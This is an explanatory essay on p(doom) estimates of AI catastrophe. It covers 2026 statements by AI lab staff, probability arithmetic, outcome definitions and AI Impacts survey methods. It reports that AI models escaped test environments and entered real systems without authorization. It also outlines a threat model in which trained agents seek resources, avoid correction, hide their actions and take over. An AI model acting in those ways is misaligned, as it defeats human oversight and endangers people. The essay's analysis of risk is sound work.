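# Estimating the Probability of AI Catastrophe and the Conditions for a Flourishing Future

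## What p(doom) means and who states it

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The p is standard notation for probability. The term began as a dark in-joke among people who worry about AI, and for years few others used it. It became the subject of wide public dispute in September 2026, after staff at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote that the technology might kill everyone and one of them estimated the probability.

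### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and said the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026), he wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, whereas Anthropic's staff understood them well but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Earlier that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments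 and got into real computer systems without authorization.

AI researchers had resigned with warnings before, but this time more current employees publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

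The next day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had long been one of the field's relative optimists, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) describes a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Later in the month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his own estimate in a video collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, not in reply to Coxon. According to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, he gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high".

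Many people took this for marketing. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that observers widely read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to frighten people. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so gained nothing from a higher valuation. That seems a good defense of Coxon, but it is less help to Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. The better evidence for their sincerity is probably that people in the field had been saying much the same for years before any listing was expected, as Lichtenberg (2026) also noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Christiano said that he held no OpenAI equity.

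Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called worries about AI catastrophe "made up", and that the US president and Chinese authorities also dismissed them. The software engineer Jake Gold made a more careful complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argued that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a science team assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. This fairly describes how the number spread. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

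### What kind of number it is

Every p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone believes a claim. Christiano described his figures as "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and said he had no model that would produce precise or stable estimates. An insurer can measure how often houses burn down by counting the fires in a year. Someone who states a p(doom) has nothing to count, like a juror who is 80% sure that a defendant set a particular fire.

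Forecasters often find it easier to work in odds, which divide the probability that something happens by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Odds make differences near the extremes more visible. For example, a one-point increase from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds. Suppose someone gives 40% to the arrival of superintelligence by 2035, and 25% to an AI takeover if it does arrive by then. Her probability for takeover by that route is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. Asked for her p(doom), she could say "a quarter" or "a tenth" and be honest both times, so a figure that comes without its condition may mislead by a wide margin. (Speakers also differ in what they count as doom and by when.)

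Christiano's two figures, a 15% risk over three years and a 4% risk in the first, imply a conditional probability that he did not state. The second and third years account for the remaining 11 percentage points. The chance of getting through the first year is 96%, so the risk over the next two years, conditional on getting through the first, is 0.11 / 0.96, about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year. His numbers imply that he expects the danger to grow, which fits his view that the critical step, the full automation of AI research, might come within months or might take several years.

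Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days when it forecast a 10% chance of rain. Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so no one can directly check whether a p(doom) is well calibrated. We can only look at how the same person has done on other questions, and it is not obvious how much we can learn from that record.

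### Why some researchers expect danger

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die.

AI developers don't write a model's behavior line by line. They train it, partly by rewarding it for scoring well on tasks. Christiano worries that such training can produce agents whose real goal is reward, or something that merely coincided with reward during training. An agent like that would often do better by gathering resources, avoiding correction and hiding what it has done, because those things help with almost any goal. Engineers can catch this behavior in a weak system and retrain it. But once AI systems do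 all of the research that improves AI, each improvement yields more and better researchers. Christiano thinks that within six months of that point, the field could see more algorithmic progress than in the near-decade since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. On this argument, superintelligent systems would then arrive before anyone knew how to align them. He expects that people would permanently lose control of such systems, and that most people could die.

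Some steps of this argument have better support than others. Marks points out that nobody asked the models to break out of their test environments that summer, so there is now good evidence that trained agents can do serious harm that no one asked for. This does not show that an agent would seek lasting control. Marks also writes that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behavior but have no method that robustly aligns them; the plan, insofar as there is one, is for today's models to become good enough at alignment to align their successors. The feedback loop in AI research is more speculative, and Christiano himself calls the evidence about its strength very uncertain.

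Catastrophe could also come from people using powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists this possibility alongside misalignment, and some people include it in their p(doom).

### How the term spread

People usually credit the programmer Tim Tyler with the first use of "p(doom)", in a May 25, 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and the future of AI. The term stayed within that forum and AI research circles for more than a decade.

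The best-known early estimate is from *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next century at 1 in 10. He put the chance from all causes together at 1 in 6. In his estimate, AI therefore posed a greater risk than nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and all natural hazards combined.

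The term p(doom) came into general use after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, began to warn the public that spring and summer. On May 30 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the industry. The list on Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability or date, which is probably part of why so many people could sign it. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both agree that it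 deserves priority. Over the next three years, interviewers asked nearly everyone in the field for their probability.

### Individual estimates

Many figures in circulation are paraphrases, or percentages that a journalist derived from a remark. Yann LeCun, for example, who led AI research at Meta, is often listed at below 0.01%. That figure seems to come from his remark that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, which didn't include a number. TechSpot quotes his answer when the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he gave no number there either.

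Several of the high figures below come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations to work on alignment. He and Soares had strong reason to pick alarming quotations, so their selection is weak evidence of which views are typical among experts. Hinton's words are in *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, a reference list that cites a clip of him speaking.

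| Speaker | Date | Figure | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | 2024 | none given | "complete B.S." | TechSpot |
| "15", founder of the website 15.ai | September 2026 | below 1% | "P(humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI) < 1%" | post on X |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | above 10% | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI nonprofit board | September 2026 | 4% and 15% | "4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years" | Christiano |
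| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | July 2023 | about 20% | "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | interview |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Emad Mostaque, co-founder of Stability AI | December 2024 | 50% | "My P(doom) is 50%" | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
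| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 2024 | above 50% | "I actually think the risk is more than 50% regarding the existential threat" | *Sources* |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 2023 | 70% | "I think AI doom is 70% likely" | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | above 80% | "my p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past" | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
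| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | none given | "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | title of their book |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 400 in odds, from 1 to 99 or lower for "15" to 4 to 1 or higher for Hendrycks. Some of that gap must come from the wording, since one of them specified extinction by 2100 and the other specified nothing. Some of it is disagreement. Kokotajlo wrote that people who put doom below about 20% were "being very unreasonable", which would cover a good share of AI researchers, whose median answer in a large 2023 survey was 5%.

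One person can also hold several figures at once. Hinton's "more than 50%" was his independent impression, based on his own reading of the arguments. He lowers it to between 10% and 20% when he takes into account that other well-informed people are less worried. Forecasters call this an all-things-considered estimate. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*. These statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would get a quite different idea of what Hinton thinks. Hendrycks's figure, by contrast, changed over time, and he said it had been about 20% two years earlier.

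"Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," Hinton told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios. Some estimates do have explicit inputs, though. Bengio based his 20% mainly on two: a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade, and a somewhat better than even chance that AI systems, or the people using them, would then turn that ability against humanity on a large scale. Their product is a little over 25%, close to his stated figure. This leaves open whether the inputs deserve any more trust than the total and, more broadly, how anyone can responsibly make such an estimate. A separate question is what would make the outcome good. Even if a p(doom) of 10% were correct, it would not establish what has to go right in the remaining 90%, or how good a future that merely avoids catastrophe would be.

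## Fixing the outcome, the deadline and the conditions

Two people's estimates of 10% can be compared only if both say what event they mean, by what date, and on what assumptions. Many published figures leave out at least one of these. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the different questions people answer when they give a p(doom): whether AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, whether it kills us within 80 to 200 years, and whether we die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence or of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a person across the board). The same person can reasonably give very different answers. For example, a reader of King's post described people who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align. They would give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

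### What counts as doom

Human extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on its regular survey of experts, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected as well as people killed. They use "catastrophe" for outcomes humanity could recover from and "existential" for those it could not, such as extinction or a permanent totalitarian regime.

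An AI takeover is defined by AI systems gaining control, even if nobody dies. Permanent disempowerment is broader and covers any future in which people survive but never regain much say over what happens, whether AI systems seized power or people gradually handed it over.

The broadest outcome is a badly wasted future, which fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk even if everyone lives. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of AI systems that leave humanity the Solar System and keep the roughly 4 billion galaxies we could otherwise have reached. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but it falls well within Bostrom's definition. The post concludes that someone can put p(doom) at 20% and still put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 90% to 98%.

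Several commenters thought this made the term too broad. One said that a future with only 1% of humanity's potential might still be wonderful, and that in practice only losses above about 99.999% should count. Another noted that Bostrom's definition refers to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it might not be a loss if AI successors did something good with the galaxies. The difference between losing everyone and losing distant galaxies seems enormous to us humans, and a single word that covers both is not much use in a forecast. At this end of the range, a person's probability estimate depends as much on their values as on what they expect to happen.

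### Christiano's figures from 2023

Paul Christiano published separate figures for several outcomes in April 2023, in a short post called *My views on "doom"*. He had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misread them. His three main figures were:

- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI
- 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of powerful AI

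By powerful AI he meant AI good enough to make human labor obsolete, and by "most" he meant more than half.

Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AI systems build. His 20% for mass death consists of 11% for deaths in a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. His 46% for a ruined future is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future during a period of very fast change, such as driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

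We can rearrange these into outcomes that don't overlap:

| What happens | Probability | Takeover? | Most people die? | Future ruined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Humanity ruins its future some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |
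| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |
| Total for "yes" | | 22% | 20% | 46% |

The takeover and death figures share the 11% in the top row, so adding 22% to 20% would count those futures twice. The last figure is much the largest because it contains both of the others and the extra 15% as well. In more than half of the ruined futures (26 of the 46 percentage points), most people are still alive. (The split is approximate, since the deaths have a ten-year limit and the takeovers don't, but Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years anyway.)

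Christiano could have given his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the questioner meant. The answer also depends on which causes count. He would not describe a war that broke out amid rapid technological change as death "from AI", even if AI had sped up the change. Someone who counted only what AI systems themselves do to us would answer 22%.

The exact values are too rough to read much into. Christiano asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The way the outcomes nest does seem reliable, because it would hold for anyone's numbers.

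Comparing proportions can also reveal a disagreement that isn't visible in the totals. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he gave at least 9% to extinction by 2050. Extinction by that date therefore made up at least three quarters of his p(doom). Christiano's figures include a less severe outcome, the death of most people within ten years of powerful AI, and it occurs in at most 20 in 46 ruined futures, or 43%. Christiano thought a bad future more likely than Buterin did, but he also thought people would be more likely to survive to see it if it happened.

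### With and without superintelligence

Some estimates assume that superintelligence arrives, and others include the chance that it never does. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 20% if superintelligence arrives by then, and gives a 50% chance that it will. The risk by that route is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. But weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone to design a pathogen, so she has to add the risk in the other half of cases. If that is 2%, it contributes 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, and her unconditional estimate is 11%. In general, with S for the arrival of superintelligence and a vertical bar for "given":

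P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom | S) + P(not S) × P(doom | not S)

She gets the conditional estimate from the unconditional one by subtracting the 1% that has nothing to do with superintelligence and dividing the remaining 10% by 50%.

Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the next century starts from about a one-in-two chance that somebody will develop AI able to outperform humans at almost every task in that time. If nearly all of the risk comes from such AI, his estimate conditional on its development must be about 1 in 5. That assumption is uncertain because, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes, Ord did not spell out what he counted as "unaligned AI".

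People with quite different views can give the same unconditional estimate. One person might think superintelligence is almost certain to arrive by 2050 and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another might think it has a 20% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both would give an unconditional estimate of about 10%. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, the first person would hardly change her estimate, but the second would raise his to 50%.

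Other assumptions concern how people respond. *Yudkowsky on Don't use p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, recommends at least separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. The first figure depends on how hard the problem is, and the second also depends on how competently humanity deals with it. A commenter objected that developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure could be far too high as a forecast, and people will quote it as one anyway. I think the distinction is still useful, but only if speakers repeat the assumption every time. Christiano's 15%, for example, allowed for people doing their best to prevent a takeover, and he said it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort.

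The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how far the assumptions can move a number when the outcome stays fixed. In May and June 2026 it asked experts for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, under two scenarios for the years to 2030. In the slow one AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

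| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

All six figures describe the same kind of event, but the largest is 125 times the smallest. None is the experts' overall estimate, which would also require a probability for each scenario.

### Deadlines and yearly risk

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for the next decade, while Ord's 10% was for the next century. To compare them, we can convert each to a yearly risk. Call the total risk P, the number of years T and the risk in each year p. If p is the same every year, the chance of getting through all T years is the chance of getting through one year, multiplied by itself T times:

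1 - P = (1 - p)^T

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is constant, a total risk of 10% over ten years means a yearly risk of 1 - 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. A total of 10% over a hundred years means a yearly risk of about 0.105%. A yearly risk of 1.05% for 74 years, roughly until 2100, would come to a total of about 54%. Multiplying 1.05% by 74 gives 78%, which is too high because a catastrophe can only happen in a given year if it hasn't happened already.

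A small error in a date can therefore change an estimate a good deal. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but a few lines later describes the quote as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The earlier deadline more than doubles the yearly risk.

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive guide to AI scenarios, uses the same formula to compare forecasts with safety standards. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 2,500 a year over 75 years. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. The tolerated risk for an existing dam is 1 in 10,000 a year. Globaia does not convert the 10% from a survey of AI researchers because the question set no date.

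These conversions assume that the danger is spread evenly over time, but many people who worry about AI think it isn't. Suppose almost all the danger comes in the year superintelligence arrives, when the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in the next decade, the risk for the decade is 10%, as before. But even if it is certain to arrive by 2100, the total risk by then is only about 20%, compared with 54% at a constant rate. The average of about 1% a year also obscures the 20% risk in the year superintelligence arrives.

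After a decade without a catastrophe, the remaining risk would differ between the two pictures. At the constant rate, people would face another 10% risk over the next ten years. On the other picture, most of the danger would be over if superintelligence had arrived, but would still lie ahead if it hadn't.

Nobody should extend Christiano's 2026 estimates beyond the years they cover. They imply a rate of nearly 6% a year after the first year, which would bring the total to about 99% by 2100, a claim he has never made. His estimates also show why a percentage without its date can mislead. In 2023 he gave a 15% probability that humans would build AI systems that take over, with no calendar deadline. His 2026 forecast is much more alarming because it gives the same probability to an irreversible loss of control within three years.

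The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not assume a constant rate either. Under rapid progress, their median answers imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. Under slow progress, the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050. These estimates are rough because the median answers to separate questions need not come from the same person. A constant rate makes more sense for a danger that recurs each year, such as somebody using AI to make a pathogen, though even that rate would change as AI and defenses improved.

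### Reading someone else's number

Four questions will usually settle what a published figure means:

1. What event does it describe, and would that event still count if most people survived?
2. By what date, and when does the clock start?
3. What does the speaker assume about the AI that people build and the safeguards they adopt?
4. What were the speaker's own words?

On the same day in 2023, two news outlets took different headline figures from one podcast interview with Christiano. *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023), in The Independent, called him ChatGPT's creator, although he had left OpenAI in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), in Fortune, quoted the interview at more length. Christiano said "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom"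 shortly after the arrival of human-level AI. He gave a separate estimate of 10% to 20% for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die.

On the first question, his post from the week before indicates that "doom" corresponds to his 46% for an irreversibly ruined future, and most people survive in most of those futures. The 50% covers the period soon after human-level AI arrives, so it has no calendar date. It assumes that such AI arrives, and it takes into account ordinary efforts to prevent a disaster. A fair headline would have given an even chance that humanity ruins its future soon after building human-level AI. To get a figure for 2040, a reader would also have to estimate how likely such AI is to arrive in time.

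## Surveying AI researchers and combining their answers

One person's p(doom) may reflect their temperament as much as the evidence, so it seems sensible to ask many people who know the field. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. The newest survey went out in December 2024 and got answers from 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 and summed them up in the title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

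Whether the median probability of an extinction-like outcome has doubled since the previous survey, from 5% to 10%, depends on which question is used. AI Impacts words the question in several ways, and one version already had a median of 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The response rate also matters. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace puts the number of people invited in 2024 in the tens of thousands, so probably fewer than 10% answered, compared with 15% the year before.

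### What AI Impacts asked and what researchers answered

The 2023 survey is the best documented. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone who had published at six venues and whose contact details it could find. The earlier surveys used only two venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts offered respondents $50 and sent several reminders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 2,778 respondents.

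Two kinds of question touched on catastrophe. One asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The outcomes ran from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the latter. The other kind asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It came in three versions, and each respondent got one at random:

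- as a result of future AI advances, with no deadline
- as a result of human inability to control future advanced AI systems, again with no deadline
- as a result of future AI advances within the next 100 years

The median answers have hardly moved in the first three surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | "Extremely bad" outcome | AI advances | Inability to control AI | Within 100 years |
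|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 5% | 10% | not asked |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Most researchers also saw a good chance that things would go well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for one that was good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, but these medians add up to only 80%. Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%, because the person in the middle on one outcome is usually not in the middle on the next.

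The 5% is not a typical answer either. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome and 25% gave it 0%, so only about a quarter gave an answer in between. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) plots every respondent's five probabilities side by side, which shows the results better than any single number.

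The typical respondent to the 2023 survey was unsure, and assigned some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### How much the wording matters

The 10% in the table is odd because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the narrower question got the higher median, twice. Different people answered each version, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that mentioning a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. One commenter on *AI Impacts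 Survey December 2023 Edition*, a LessWrong post, suggested that the 100-year limit accounts for some of the differences between versions, but called it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. The limit can't explain the difference between the two versions that have no deadline.

The difference may also be smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many say exactly 5% or 10% and few say anything in between. Suppose 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5%. The median is then 5%. If two more people in every hundred move up to 10%, the median doubles, although opinion has barely changed. Something like this seems to have happened between the versions. Grace and colleagues found that the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. The same caution applies to a doubling from one year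 to another. The share of people at or above 10% and the mean would both measure a change in opinion better than the median does.

Wording affects forecasts of when AI will arrive far more than it affects answers about extinction. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap as evidence that framing strongly affects expert surveys.

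The answers are stable across versions of the question that ask for a percentage, but they can change greatly when the format changes. Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that a group of respondents gave probabilities of extinction close to a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Perhaps people who say 5% only mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and choose that number because they were asked for a percentage.

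Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million and who wants to enter a whole number would naturally put 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would put 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. And if thinking about rare events led people to much lower numbers, those who had thought most about the subject should have given lower answers than the rest, but their answers were similar or slightly higher.

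Her first two points seem right and show that rounding can't produce the result, but they don't show that respondents had a probability in mind before they were asked. If most of them made one up on the spot, the form of the question could strongly influence their answers, and it would not be obvious which form brings out the better answer. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent. She makes a more modest case for collecting them, which is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false.

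She also concedes that it isn't clear what respondents have in mind. The direct question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% "risk of extinction" therefore overstates what they said.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If they were less worried than those who did, the published figures are too high. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, arguing that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and may not have opened the survey for that reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' broader objections to how the questions frame the subject and to the survey's links with effective altruism, a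 movement that prioritizes AI risk and funds much of the work on it.

Other parts of Grace's defense are more persuasive than her reply on the response rate itself. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%. It also found that rates fall as invitation lists grow, which implies a rate of about 10% for a list of this size. By that standard, the survey's 15% is respectable. But a survey with a respectable response rate can still be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

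Her evidence on bias is better. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part on that basis. Some could have looked at the first pages and left, but only about 15% of those who looked at any questions left without answering any, and extinction first comes up on the third page. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. Grace also calculates that even in the worst case, where the people who dropped out and the people who skipped the question were in each case the least concerned, the true median would still be 5%.

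She then looks at respondents who are unlikely to have taken part out of concern. Respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, "a great deal", so specialists in AI safety can't have made up more than about a tenth of the sample. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This seems to me close to decisive evidence that activists didn't produce the result.

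It is less decisive against the reader's objection that people who find the whole topic silly stay away. The evidence on this is thin. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said their reasons included avoiding consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Comparisons of response rates point in both directions. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of the people invited. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have made the published figure too low.

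The mean answer to the undated question about AI advances was 16.2%, and we can calculate the lowest it could have been if everyone invited had replied. If the 85% who didn't reply had all said 0%, the mean would have been 0.15 × 16.2%, or about 2.4%. That is still not negligible, even though the assumption is extreme. The median would drop to zero under the same assumption.

On the links with effective altruism, Grace reports that in 2022 she sent invitations under various affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. She also says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there was little incentive to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This doesn't rule out a subtler influence on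 which questions get asked, but half the respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

The choice of whom to survey can introduce a different kind of selection bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on the risk estimates is unclear. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful may see more danger in it than a skeptic, or may have entered the field because the danger didn't worry them.

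### Other surveys, other questions

A survey from University College London seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and argued that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, which highlights extreme promises and threats. The team coded by hand the replies to an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and found existential risk much less prominent than the public debate might suggest. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation answered the title question of its article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

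That conclusion goes further than the question allows. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because misinformation is already here. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 thought that AI's effect on misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, so the two surveys may well describe the same people. The UCL survey does show that extinction is not the first worry most AI researchers think of, which asking for a probability can't reveal. Grace considers its methods weaker than her own because it had a 4% response rate, did not choose its population transparently, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She is hardly a neutral judge, but her point about the response rate is fair, since her own survey has drawn much criticism for a rate of 15%.

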